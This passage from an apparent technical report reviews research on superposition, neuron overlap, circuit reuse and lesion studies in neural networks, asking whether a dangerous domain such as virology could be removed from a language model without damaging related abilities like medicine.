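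Incidental overlap is therefore a much greater threat when a developer removes a broad domain than when they remove a single feature. Nobody knows how many directions virology occupies in a given model, and 400 is only an illustration. A 10% loss may not cause a noticeable failure, because it shortens a feature by about 5%, which later layers might tolerate. But a developer would probably have to make similar deletions in many layers. A more careful edit could protect selected features by using a skewed projection, like the one Samanta and colleagues analyzed. But the deletion leaves only 3,696 dimensions, so no linear edit can protect more than 3,696 independent directions.

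### When directions are not random

All of these figures for 4,096 dimensions assume random directions. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that the directions of realistic features are not random. They trained the same kind of compressing network on Wikipedia text, where each feature was the presence or absence of one of 10,000 common words in a passage. Words that tend to occur together ended up with similar directions, forming clusters. The clusters were clearest when the network had 200 dimensions. They faded at 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The twelve months formed a circle, with seasonal words next to the months they occur with. Researchers had already found similar clusters and circles in language models.

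In the 2022 account, overlap is noise that the ReLU has to filter out. Prieto and colleagues showed that overlap can also help. A passage that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas, so if their directions overlap, activity for "December" improves the reconstruction of "Christmas". Deleting "December" would then remove some of the evidence for "Christmas". This kind of overlap is closer to reuse than to a side effect of limited space.

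Clustering also changes which features are damaged most. Suppose the 400 virology features are so closely related that they lie within 50 dimensions. Deleting those dimensions removes about 50/4,096, or 1.2%, of an unrelated feature's squared length, instead of 10%. But an immunology feature with half of its squared length in the same 50 dimensions loses that half, which makes clustering the worse case for a developer who wants to keep the model's medical capabilities.

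There is some evidence that language models are this crowded. Shi and colleagues describe work by Liu and others (2025), who argued that if features overlap like random directions, the loss should fall in proportion to 1/m, where m is the network's width. They found that it fell as about 1/m^0.91 in open-weight language models. The match is suggestive, but Liu and others treated each token as one feature and examined only the final layer, which produces the predictions, so the result does not show that interference causes the loss elsewhere in the network.

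According to Shi and colleagues, Lecomte and others (2024) found that features can also share a neuron when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Random starting weights can put several features on the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that favors sparse activity during training can keep them there. A polysemantic neuron therefore doesn't prove that the network ran out of dimensions, and extra width alone may not separate its features.

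### Storing features and computing with them

So far the network has only had to store features and read them back. A capability also has to compute something, and a network can pack stored features much more tightly than computations. Adler and Shavit (2024), whose proof Shi and colleagues summarize, considered networks that must compute which pairs of features are active together. The number of dimensions needed to store the answers grows only logarithmically with the number of answers. But for a network of fixed depth and precision to be able to compute any such set of answers, its width must grow at least as fast as the square root of that number.

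Whether training produces shared computation is less certain. Braun and others (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. Its loss was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and others (2026) traced that advantage to the training target, which mixed the features together. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

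Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a similar network without the mixing. With the usual squared error, it again handled half of the features and ignored the others. When they raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors more, it handled all 100. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron was used by ten to twelve features. The network relied on these combinations of neurons to tell features apart: when the researchers moved one feature's activity onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. Zeroing any neuron in such a network would damage at least ten outputs. But whether the network shared its neurons depended on the loss function, and a language model's loss resembles neither of the two used here.

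Overlap also makes it harder to trace how a network computes. If two directions overlap, a weight that serves one feature will also seem to connect to the other. A developer who follows the connections from a virology feature would therefore find some that serve no useful function. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these connections interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to explaining a model's circuits in general, rather than its behavior on one example.

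### Pressures toward separate parts

Interference hurts performance, so separate parts are useful under some conditions. Much of the evidence comes from simulated evolution. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) reviews this work and credits Kashtan and Alon (2005) with showing that changing environments favor modular networks most strongly when the changes are also modular. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) calls these changing goals "modularly varying" and defines them as goals that change over time but keep the same subproblems.

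For example, a network may have to report whether there are objects on both sides of a small artificial retina, and later whether there is an object on either side. Both goals require detecting objects on each side, and only the last step differs. If the network has a separate detector for each side, it can adapt by changing how it combines their outputs. If the detectors are intertwined with the last step, changing that step also disrupts the detectors. Kashtan and colleagues report that in simulations of logic circuits and RNA, goals that varied in this way also made evolution much faster.

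The effect is not very robust. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that it appears only when the environment changes at certain rates and does not appear in some types of network.

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), Clune, Mouret and Lipson evolved modular networks without changing the goal. The networks had to recognize patterns on both sides of an eight-pixel retina. Selection for performance alone produced networks that were not modular. Adding selection for fewer or shorter connections made them significantly more modular. The modular networks also adapted faster when the task switched between detecting objects on both sides and on either side. They needed 12 generations, while the others needed 222, according to *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022).

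Specialization can have a similar effect. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) simulated gene networks that had to produce new patterns of activity in particular parts of the body. The networks became more modular as a by-product, apparently because modularity reduced interference between groups of genes.

Ordinary language-model training lacks most of these conditions. The goal is always to predict the next token, and training doesn't penalize the network for each connection it uses. But the text does contain subproblems that recur in different combinations. Spanish grammar is useful for both a recipe and a court ruling, and arithmetic is useful in both physics and accounting. Salatiello cites studies in which training on several tasks made image-recognition and recurrent networks more modular, and suggests that modularly varying goals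 may explain this. If the same pressure acts on language models, it should separate skills that recur in different combinations, such as language and formal reasoning. That would agree with the separation between domains that Han and colleagues found. The pressure is less likely to separate virology from medicine, because texts that require one usually require much of the other.

### Networks with the same output and different insides

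Networks may be hard to separate into parts mainly because of how they are trained, rather than because they have too few dimensions. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) proposed that training toward a fixed objective tends to organize a network badly. In what they call a fractured entangled representation, the network splits a single concept into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts. It may have one procedure for counting bricks and another for counting apples. Behaviors that should be independent also interfere with one another, so changing the hair color in a generated picture also changes the leaves behind it. They suggest that superposition and polysemantic neurons are probably consequences of this disorder. Their ideal is a unified factored representation, which encodes each regularity once and keeps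 independent regularities separate.

Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the program mutated and recombined the small neural networks that drew them. Each network draws one picture by computing every pixel's hue, saturation and brightness from the pixel's coordinates and its distance from the center. Researchers can therefore display any neuron's activity across all the pixels as a picture too.

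Kumar and colleagues took a network that users had bred to produce a picture of a skull and converted it to ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but random initial weights, to reproduce the skull. The two outputs looked identical.

The networks had little in common internally. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network had 12 layers of irregular patchwork and became symmetric only at the output. When the researchers changed one weight at a time in the bred network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink. In the trained network, changing a weight only distorted the skull.

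Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the trained network had tidy features along rotated directions, like the two features at 45 degrees. The disorder remained when they redrew the network's activity along its principal components, the directions in which it varies most, and when they changed the weights along random directions instead of one at a time. They found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple.

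The comparison supports Fodor's warning against inferring mechanisms from abilities. The two networks produce the same output for every possible input, yet only one has a separate control for the skull's mouth. Fracture also makes removal harder, because if a model has several procedures for the same skill, a developer who removes one may leave the others working.

A unified representation can reduce forgetting but does not always prevent it. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, built networks by hand to compute y = |x| so that a single weight could control the slope on both sides of zero. They repeatedly trained these networks and ordinary ones toward a new slope and back, using only positive x. The ordinary networks lost much more of the function for negative x. In the hand-built networks, both sides changed together when the change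 in slope suited the networks' structure, but too large a change could break that structure.

The shared weight helps when an update should apply everywhere, but it makes it difficult for a developer to alter only one side, because it controls both. Unification is a form of reuse, as this report uses the term. Factoring might make a mechanism for reasoning about immune responses easy to find, but virology and vaccine design would still share it.

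### From skulls to language models

Later experiments suggest that gradient descent can produce more orderly networks under different conditions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed neurons whose activity closely matched that of another neuron in the same layer, then retrained the rest. In one case this reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons showed clearer, more symmetric patterns. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not produce comparable order. The results also depended on depth, and the best number of layers differed for each picture.

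Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a term to the loss instead. A second network learns to compress the first network's activations, and the first is trained to make them easy to compress. This gave a butterfly network more regular activations. It also helped a small transformer learn division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. Networks often memorize the training examples for such a task long before they can solve new ones. With the extra term, the transformer learned to solve new examples in about one-twelfth as many steps as with weight decay alone. Sheppard and colleagues did not test whether anything was easier to remove from the more regular networks.

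It is still uncertain how the orderly networks arose. Picbreeder's users liked symmetric pictures, and symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors well before the skull did. Kumar and colleagues think this open-ended search matters more than the evolutionary algorithm, since the same algorithm produced bloated networks when researchers gave it a fixed target picture. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a version of Picbreeder in which AI models choose the pictures. That version's skull network was less orderly than the original Picbreeder's but more orderly than those evolved toward a fixed target. Changing a weight usually left a recognizable skull, but no weight neatly controlled the mouth or an eye.

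These networks show that an orderly solution and a disorderly one can produce the same output, and that gradient descent can find the disorderly one. They are much weaker evidence that language models are disorderly. A skull network learns a single picture from a complete grid of pixels, so it can succeed without using the picture's symmetry. A language model is trained on addition in many contexts and has to handle new sums, so it benefits more from a general method. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that more data might unify a fractured network, and that transformers differ from their networks in ways that could help or hurt.

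Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is mostly behavioral. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in three out of three trials, but each time it wrongly gave ten as the total of three chickens, two ducks and four geese. They take this as clear evidence that the model used separate procedures for different objects, but one unreliable procedure that certain words disrupt could produce the same results. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, which they say could mean either that the model had unified its methods of addition or that it had learned enough separate ones. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to find out which components the model uses to count pencils and which it uses to count geese.

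## Which neurons and circuits different tasks use

Researchers can look for separate parts in a network without considering tasks. They treat the network as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as connections of different strengths, and search for groups of neurons that are connected much more strongly within the group than to other groups, as in Simon's nearly decomposable systems. Filan and others found in 2020 that ordinary training produces some such structure. But the groups alone cannot show whether a model uses the same components to count pencils and geese.

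Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, pointed out that it was unclear whether such groups had separate functions. Two computations can also use different weights but pass through the same neurons, which then do little more than carry signals. So they looked for the weights that each task needs. They froze a trained network and multiplied each weight by a switch that is either 0 or 1. Then they trained only the switches to do one task, with a penalty for leaving them on, so that only the weights the task needs stay on.

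In one experiment by Csordás and colleagues, a network had to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. It learned a separate adder for each sum, although it could have used one for both. When the researchers removed the weights that a simple feedforward network needed for the first sum, its accuracy on that sum fell from 100% to 20%, but its accuracy on the second was still 94%. In another experiment, the network received all its numbers through the same inputs and had to either add or multiply them. It shared more weights between these two operations, especially in its first and last layers. The researchers concluded that sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on whether the operations were alike.

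### Patching activations

Most newer maps come from activation patching, which replaces a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on another. For example, the prompts "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet" call for "are" and "is". A researcher runs the model on the first prompt but gives one neuron its activation from the second. If this makes the model less likely to predict "are", the neuron helps make the verb agree with its subject.

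This takes one run for each neuron and each pair of prompts. Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, has about 1.8 million MLP neurons, so testing each of them on 1,000 pairs would take nearly two billion runs. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all neurons at once, from one run on each prompt and one calculation of gradients. The score of neuron i is

attributionᵢ = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) · ∂m/∂zᵢ,

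where zᵢ and zᵢ′ are the neuron's activations on the original and the alternative prompt. The quantity m is the difference between the scores that the model gives the two answers before it turns them into probabilities.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and m rises by 0.2 for each unit of activation. The neuron's score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4, an estimate of how much m would fall if the researcher made the swap. A neuron scores high only if its activation differs between the prompts and the answer depends on that activation. The estimate assumes that m changes linearly with the activation, so it can be wrong when the swap changes the activation a lot.

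### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues used this method for the largest comparison so far of reasoning tasks with one another and with language. They used eight language tasks, 20 formal reasoning tasks (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine physical reasoning tasks and nine social reasoning tasks. They chose these domains because each one relies on a different network of brain regions in humans. Every task consisted of pairs of prompts that differ in one relevant detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, or "Ali just won the competition" and "Ali just lost the competition". Unlike mixture-of-experts models, the six models they tested have no separate sub-networks built in.

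The researchers counted a task only if the model answered both prompts correctly in at least 60% of the task's pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. For each task, they then listed the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the highest scores, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one list.

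The average overlap of 12.9% within domains means that two tasks' lists shared about 23% of their neurons, and the 3.0% across domains means that they shared about 6%. Two random lists would share 0.1%. So tasks from different domains share far more neurons than chance would produce, but even two tasks from the same domain have mostly different top neurons.

Han and colleagues tested whether the listed neurons matter by ablating the neurons listed for one task while the model did another. To ablate a neuron, they gave it the activation it would have had on the alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

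| Domain of the ablated neurons | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

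Formal reasoning strongly affects the average loss of 25.9 points because it supplies 380 of the 580 pairs of tasks from the same domain. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19 points. Nine of the 20 formal tasks are arithmetic, and several of these use the same kind of sum, once in digits and once in words, so some of their overlap is unsurprising. But arithmetic also shared more neurons with computer code than with physical reasoning.

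The evidence for a separate social domain is weak. Ablating neurons from other domains lowered scores on the social tasks by 3.7 points, about half as much as ablating social neurons did. Neither this difference nor the one between 7.9 and 2.0 points was statistically significant.

Language was the most separate of the four domains, as Fodor would have expected. But he would not have expected reasoning to divide into parts too. The tasks only partly test his view, because each is a short problem within one domain and doesn't require connecting beliefs about different subjects.

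An algorithm that grouped the tasks by neuron overlap alone produced four groups that largely matched the four domains, with an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tasks in the same domain use similar words, which could by itself make their neurons overlap, but grouping the tasks by the similarity of their text gave an agreement of at most 0.39.

As another check, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, an older model with 124 million parameters. It got both prompts right in 77% of the language pairs, but in only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social pairs. These three figures are below chance because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both prompts. Its overlap was still 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, though the ratio fell to 1.6 without the language tasks. By a standard measure of effect size, the overall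 effect was 0.37 in GPT-2 and at least 0.68 in each large model. These figures don't support the researchers' description of the effect in GPT-2 as an order of magnitude weaker than in the large models.

The comparison makes it unlikely that the tasks' wording alone produces the four-way division. It does not show that a model needs this division to solve the tasks, because GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size and training.

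The researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set its language neurons to zero, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors. When they set its physical neurons to zero, it wrote grammatically but wrongly claimed that the heated band would return more closely to its original length. This is a double dissociation, but only in a single example, and Butterfill's caution about such patterns applies here too.

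### What paired prompts leave out

A neuron that has the same activation on both prompts gets a score of zero, however much the answer depends on it. For example, the model might be unable to add without a neuron that detects the plus sign, but that neuron would be equally active for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so it would never appear on the list. The list also omits any other machinery that works the same way on both prompts, which probably includes much of what different tasks share, so the domains may look more separate than they are.

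Ablation does not fill this gap, because swapping a neuron's activation between the two prompts changes nothing if the activation is the same on both. Han and colleagues also scored only MLP neurons, not attention heads, and only at the last token before the answer. Their map therefore leaves out anything the model computed on earlier tokens, unless it also shows up in the MLP neurons at that last token.

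The researchers tested whether their results depend on the length of the lists. With the top 0.05% of neurons, overlap was 5.4 times as high within domains as across them. With the top 5%, it was only 1.4 times as high (14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them). Some of this convergence is expected, because longer lists from the same network are bound to overlap more.

Ablation in Qwen2.5-32B followed the same pattern. Ablating the top 0.1% of neurons lowered scores by 18.3 points within a domain and 2.0 points in other domains, while ablating the top 5% lowered them by 43.0 and 16.6 points. A developer would face a trade-off, because ablating enough neurons to destroy most of a capability also removes many that other domains need.

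They also ablated the same neurons in this model by replacing each activation with its average or with zero, instead of with the activation from the alternative prompt. Each domain's neurons still mattered most to that domain, but the losses were much smaller. For formal reasoning, the loss within the domain was 32.9 points with activations from the alternative prompt, 8.0 with averages and 6.2 with zeros. For physical reasoning, the losses were 14.9, 1.8 and 3.7 points.

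The swap has a larger effect because it makes the neurons supply evidence for the wrong answer. Replacing their values with averages or zeros only removes their contribution, which is closer to what a developer would do to remove a capability. The model could still mostly do the tasks after that, so the neurons on the list can be used to mislead the model about a task, but removing them does not remove the ability.

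These checks make it unlikely that the difference between domains came from the choice of cutoff or ablation method. But every list came from the same scores, so the checks cannot detect the shared components that paired prompts leave out.

### Circuits with shared parts

A list of important neurons may also be too short to do the task by itself. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026), in *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, therefore looked for circuits that are sufficient for a task. They scored the connections between attention heads and MLPs with a more accurate version of attribution patching, which calculates gradients at several points between the two prompts. They kept the connections with the largest effects and gave all the others their activations from the alternative prompt. The faithfulness of the resulting circuit is

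F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅),

where m is the performance of the whole model, m_C is its performance with only the circuit intact, and m_∅ is its performance when everything has activations from the alternative prompt. A circuit with F = 1 does the task as well as the whole model. For each task, they took the smallest circuit with F of at least 0.85.

They did this for ten tasks in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks tested formal skills, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The other five tested functional skills, which use language to reason, recall facts or keep track of a situation. Neuroscientists such as Fedorenko believe the human brain has one network for grammar and word meanings. If a model had one too, its formal circuits should overlap a lot with each other and little with the functional ones.

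The median overlap between a formal and a functional circuit was low, at 11%. But two formal circuits overlapped by only 15%, so Hanna and colleagues found no single network for formal skills. The two groups separated more clearly when they ran one task's circuit on another task. Formal circuits recovered a median of 11% of the model's performance on other formal tasks, and functional circuits recovered 14% on other functional tasks. When the circuit and the task came from different groups, the medians were 1% and 5%. The difference was clearer for circuits made of whole components or single neurons. Still, a circuit that recovers 11% of the performance on a similar task is far from being a general mechanism for grammar.

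Every one of their circuits included all of the model's MLP layers, and most of the connections that all the circuits shared ran from one MLP to another, from the early layers to the late ones. Leaving out these shared connections cut the circuits to half their size or less, but the median overlap fell only from 11% to 10%. This is consistent with Han and colleagues' findings, because an MLP layer contains thousands of neurons and two tasks can use different ones in the same layer. Comparing only whole layers would therefore make all the tasks look entangled.

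The two studies differ on language. Han and colleagues found ten times as much overlap within language as between language and the other domains, whereas the formal circuits of Hanna and colleagues overlapped only slightly more with each other than with the rest. The choice of tasks may explain part of this difference. Three of the eight language tasks in the larger study test whether a noun agrees with a word like "this" or "these", and models seem to use the same units for different kinds of agreement (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*). A model may therefore have shared units for agreement without having a module for grammar as a whole.

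### The same heads for names and colors

Overlap figures do not show what the shared parts do. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) worked out what they do for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the first, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and it must continue with "Matthew". In the second, it reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must give the pencil's color.

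The model solves both tasks in nearly the same way. Some attention heads detect a repeated word, "Robert" in the first task and "pencil" in the second. Other heads pass this information to a last group, which copies one of the candidates into the answer. Only the middle step differs. With names, it makes the copying heads ignore the repeated one, and with colors, it makes them focus on the object the question is about. Of the 32 most important heads in the two circuits, 25 belonged to both.

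On the color task, GPT-2 Medium chose the right color only 49.6% of the time. The heads that suppress the repeated name in the name task were also active, but they suppressed all the colors about equally. When the researchers adjusted four heads to make the color circuit behave more like the name circuit, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The later heads responded as expected from the name task, so the two tasks share a working mechanism as well as a set of active heads.

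This is a clear case of reuse. Names and colors are unrelated subjects, but both tasks require the model to pick one of several candidates from earlier text. A developer who removed the copying heads to stop a model from identifying who received a gift would also damage its answers about colored pencils. Tests on subjects similar to gift-giving would not reveal this damage, because it affects tasks that use the same operation, whatever their subject.

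It's unclear how common such reuse is. Merullo and colleagues note that the circuit for the name task has essentially no overlap with the one GPT-2 Small uses to continue "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year. Hanna and colleagues studied the name and color tasks in their larger models, along with a task about which box contains which object. These three circuits overlapped by an average of 27%, more than most pairs of circuits did but much less than the 78% in GPT-2 Medium. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 27% measures shared connections and the 78% measures shared heads. Two tasks can use the same head through different connections.

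*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes that one shouldn't assume either that components are reused in a new setting or that they aren't. It also notes a problem with its comparison of a symbolic task and a task in ordinary language. Both required a yes or no answer, so the shared components might weigh the evidence or might only produce the answer. A similar doubt applies to the physical tasks in Han and colleagues' study, seven of which used the same template and asked for one of two labels. Their controls for similar wording reduce this doubt but don't remove it.

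### Modules without predefined tasks

All these maps start from tasks that people chose. A network might be divided along other lines, which comparing language, arithmetic and physics would miss. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, used an algorithm to look for these divisions. They recorded how active each neuron was on each text in a varied set, in three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The algorithm then sorted both neurons and texts into K groups. It chose the groups so that each group's neurons were as active as possible on that group's texts, while keeping the groups from becoming too unequal in size.

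The groups made sense to people. With 10 groups, one dealt with algorithmic programming and another with writing. With 20, programming split into groups such as debugging and software development, and writing split into creative, formal and professional writing. In the 7-billion-parameter model with 15 groups, a simple classifier could identify the category of a new text 82% of the time from each group's average activity. K-means, an ordinary clustering method, reached 79%.

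These results are weaker evidence of separate modules than they seem. The algorithm assigns every neuron to exactly one group, so the groups could not have overlapped whatever the network was like. Yu and colleagues adopted this rule as a simplification and note that a neuron may take part in other functions. A neuron can also be active on programming texts without helping the model to program, and the main experiments include no ablations to check whether it helps. Armstrong and colleagues' classifier also showed that identifying categories does not require separate neurons.

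The algorithm's division depends on K, and programming can be one group or several, so there may be no single correct number of modules. A developer who wants to remove virology would have to find out at which level, if any, it separates from the rest of biology.

### When the groups form

Han and colleagues suggest that models specialize because using separate neurons keeps computations from interfering with one another. Predicting the next word of a detective novel, for example, may require logic, physics and an understanding of motives at the same time. Separate neurons would also let the model learn about one domain without overwriting what it has learned about another. Saving energy, a common explanation for specialization in brains, cannot be the reason, because training does not penalize a transformer for using more neurons.

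In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) trained a 410-million-parameter model from scratch and applied attribution patching at every step to see how the groups arise. They listed the top 1% of neurons for each of 14 tasks in language, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

Some overlap existed before training. Two tasks were about nouns that agree with words like "this" and "these", one with regular plurals and the other with irregular ones. When the model's weights were still random, these tasks shared 15% of their top neurons, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Their prompts are built alike, so they presumably affect the same random neurons. The overlap changed little for 17 training steps, then rose suddenly at step 19 and again at step 80, when it passed 50% and the model had trained on about 170 million tokens. A second run had similar jumps at slightly different steps.

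The model was barely learning the physical tasks, and overlap between them did not develop in this way. Apart from one brief increase, two physical tasks shared about as many neurons as two tasks from different domains. Li and Li propose that groups form only in domains that a model is learning, which agrees with the GPT-2 comparison.

They also argue that avoiding interference cannot be what creates the groups, because the pattern exists before learning starts. This claim is stronger than their evidence supports. The early overlap is between two nearly identical tasks, so it does little to explain why language would later separate from physical reasoning. The study also covers only the first steps of training in two runs of one small model. But it shows that random lists are too low a standard of comparison. Part of the overlap between similar tasks comes from how the prompts affect any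 network with this architecture, so researchers who measure overlap in a trained model should subtract the overlap they find in an untrained one.

The groups' membership still changed a great deal after the overlap had risen. In one run, 2,303 neurons belonged at some point to the set that the two noun tasks shared. Only 165 of them were in it at both step 24 and step 80, and 1,124 joined or left at least three times. If a developer had listed the neurons for later removal at this stage of training, the list would soon have been outdated.

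### Which claims the maps can support

The maps give good evidence for functional specialization, at least between broad domains. Language differs from reasoning in both of the larger comparisons, and Han and colleagues found the same division in six models from four families. The evidence that formal, physical and social reasoning differ from one another comes mainly from their study and is weakest for social reasoning.

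It is harder to show that a capability is localized. The top 0.1% of neurons for a task contain only part of what it needs, and setting them to zero leaves most of the ability in place. Two tasks in the same domain also have mostly different top neurons. Circuits are more complete, since they can do most of a task alone, but a circuit for one task does poorly on others of the same kind. Neither method has found a set of components that one could call the model's capacity for formal reasoning.

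None of these experiments tests encapsulation. To test it, researchers would have to vary the social information around a fixed physical problem and check whether the neurons used for physical reasoning still do the same thing.

For studying separability, the maps are most useful for predicting which other capabilities will be damaged when the neurons for one are ablated. Han and colleagues put code and arithmetic in the same domain and found that they share neurons. Such a map would predict the damage to mathematics that Armstrong and colleagues caused by ablating code neurons in other models.

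No one has made a comparable map of the neurons used for virology and medicine, and the 46 tasks do not cover knowledge of any academic subject. A developer could write paired prompts about viral replication and about vaccines, then compare the neurons that each set depends on. A large overlap would be a reason to expect that removing one subject would damage the other, but a small overlap would be less informative, because the comparison would miss any shared neurons that have the same activation on both prompts of every pair.

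## What breaks when parts are taken out

A map of the neurons each task uses predicts what removing some of them will break. Neuropsychologists have long reasoned in the opposite direction, inferring the parts of a healthy mind from what patients with brain injuries can no longer do. Researchers who remove neurons from a language model often reason the same way, so the method's known weaknesses apply to their work too.

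### What a dissociation shows

In a single dissociation, damage leaves a person much worse at one task than at another. This is weak evidence of separate parts, because one task may demand more of a part that both use. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with a damaged knee who can walk normally but cannot run, even though walking also uses the knee.

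A double dissociation requires two patients with opposite patterns of impairment. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria describes a well-known pair. One patient could read every regular word and every invented word, but only 47% of irregular words. The other could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Some psychologists concluded that reading uses two separate modules, one that applies spelling rules and one that looks up whole words.

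Opposite patterns can also come from a single shared resource. Suppose a mildly injured patient scores 80% on task 1 and 60% on task 2, while a badly injured patient scores 20% and 40%. The first patient does better on task 1 than on task 2, and the second does the reverse, but the first scores higher than the second on both tasks. This would happen if both tasks used the same resource and performance on task 1 fell faster as the resource shrank. This explanation fails if each patient outscores the other on one task, because having more of a useful resource shouldn't make anyone worse.

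*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) showed that a network without separate modules can produce a double dissociation. The network pronounced written words by way of their meanings. Letters fed through a hidden layer to units that represented meaning, and clean-up units then corrected errors in the meaning. Removing connections between the letters and the hidden layer mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired the reading of concrete words. Human patients show both patterns. One could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, and another could read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words.

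Concrete words had more features of meaning in this network than abstract words, so they depended more on the clean-up units. Concrete and abstract words both used both sets of connections, but to different degrees. Bullinaria accepts the result and thinks the only disagreement is about whether to call the two damaged places modules.

Chance can produce opposite patterns too. Malharin and colleagues trained ten simpler networks, made ten copies of each, and removed random connections between letters and meanings. Most of the 100 damaged networks became worse at abstract words than at concrete ones, but at every level of damage a few showed the reverse. A psychologist who examined one network of each kind would have found a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* explains similar results in another network as the two tails of a bell curve. Researchers should therefore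 look at the average effect of many lesions, not just the most striking pair.

Such accidents are especially common in small networks, where a single unit can determine an answer. Bullinaria found that larger networks, when damaged at random, usually lost items in a consistent order. The items a network had learned fastest, because they were frequent or followed a rule, survived longest. Similarly, random damage to a language model might harm virology before it harmed everyday knowledge, even if no neuron specialized in either. A targeted lesion is therefore convincing evidence of specialization only if it harms virology more selectively than random lesions do.

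Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested what can be learned by disabling parts of a machine that engineers fully understand. They simulated the processor of an early game console and disabled its transistors one at a time, checking whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were needed for only one game, so a researcher might conclude that certain transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this reading "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an addition, and a transistor needed for only one of these three games may be needed for many other games.

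The psychologist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociations can't serve as a general rule for discovering modules, although even a single dissociation can count against theories that can't reproduce it. A dissociation shows that the damaged components matter more to one tested task than to another, for that kind and amount of damage. That may be enough for a developer who wants a model to fail at virology and still do everything else, whether or not the removed neurons count as a module. But the developer could miss damage to abilities that weren't tested, just as disabling a transistor needed for Donkey Kong looks harmless to someone who tests only Space Invaders and Pitfall.

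### Skills that depend on simpler skills

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied how to get a model that has one skill and little else, the reverse of the virology problem. They first asked whether a network can learn a narrow skill in isolation.

The test used strings of zeros and ones. The parity of a group of bits is 1 if the group contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Each string starts with control bits that determine which groups count. For example, suppose group P is 101 and group Q is 100. If only P's control bit is on, the right answer is 0, because P contains two ones. If only Q's is on, the answer is 1. If both are on, the answer is the parity of all six bits, which is 1. The network can find it by counting all the ones, or by working out the parities of P and Q separately, 0 and 1, and taking the parity of those two results.

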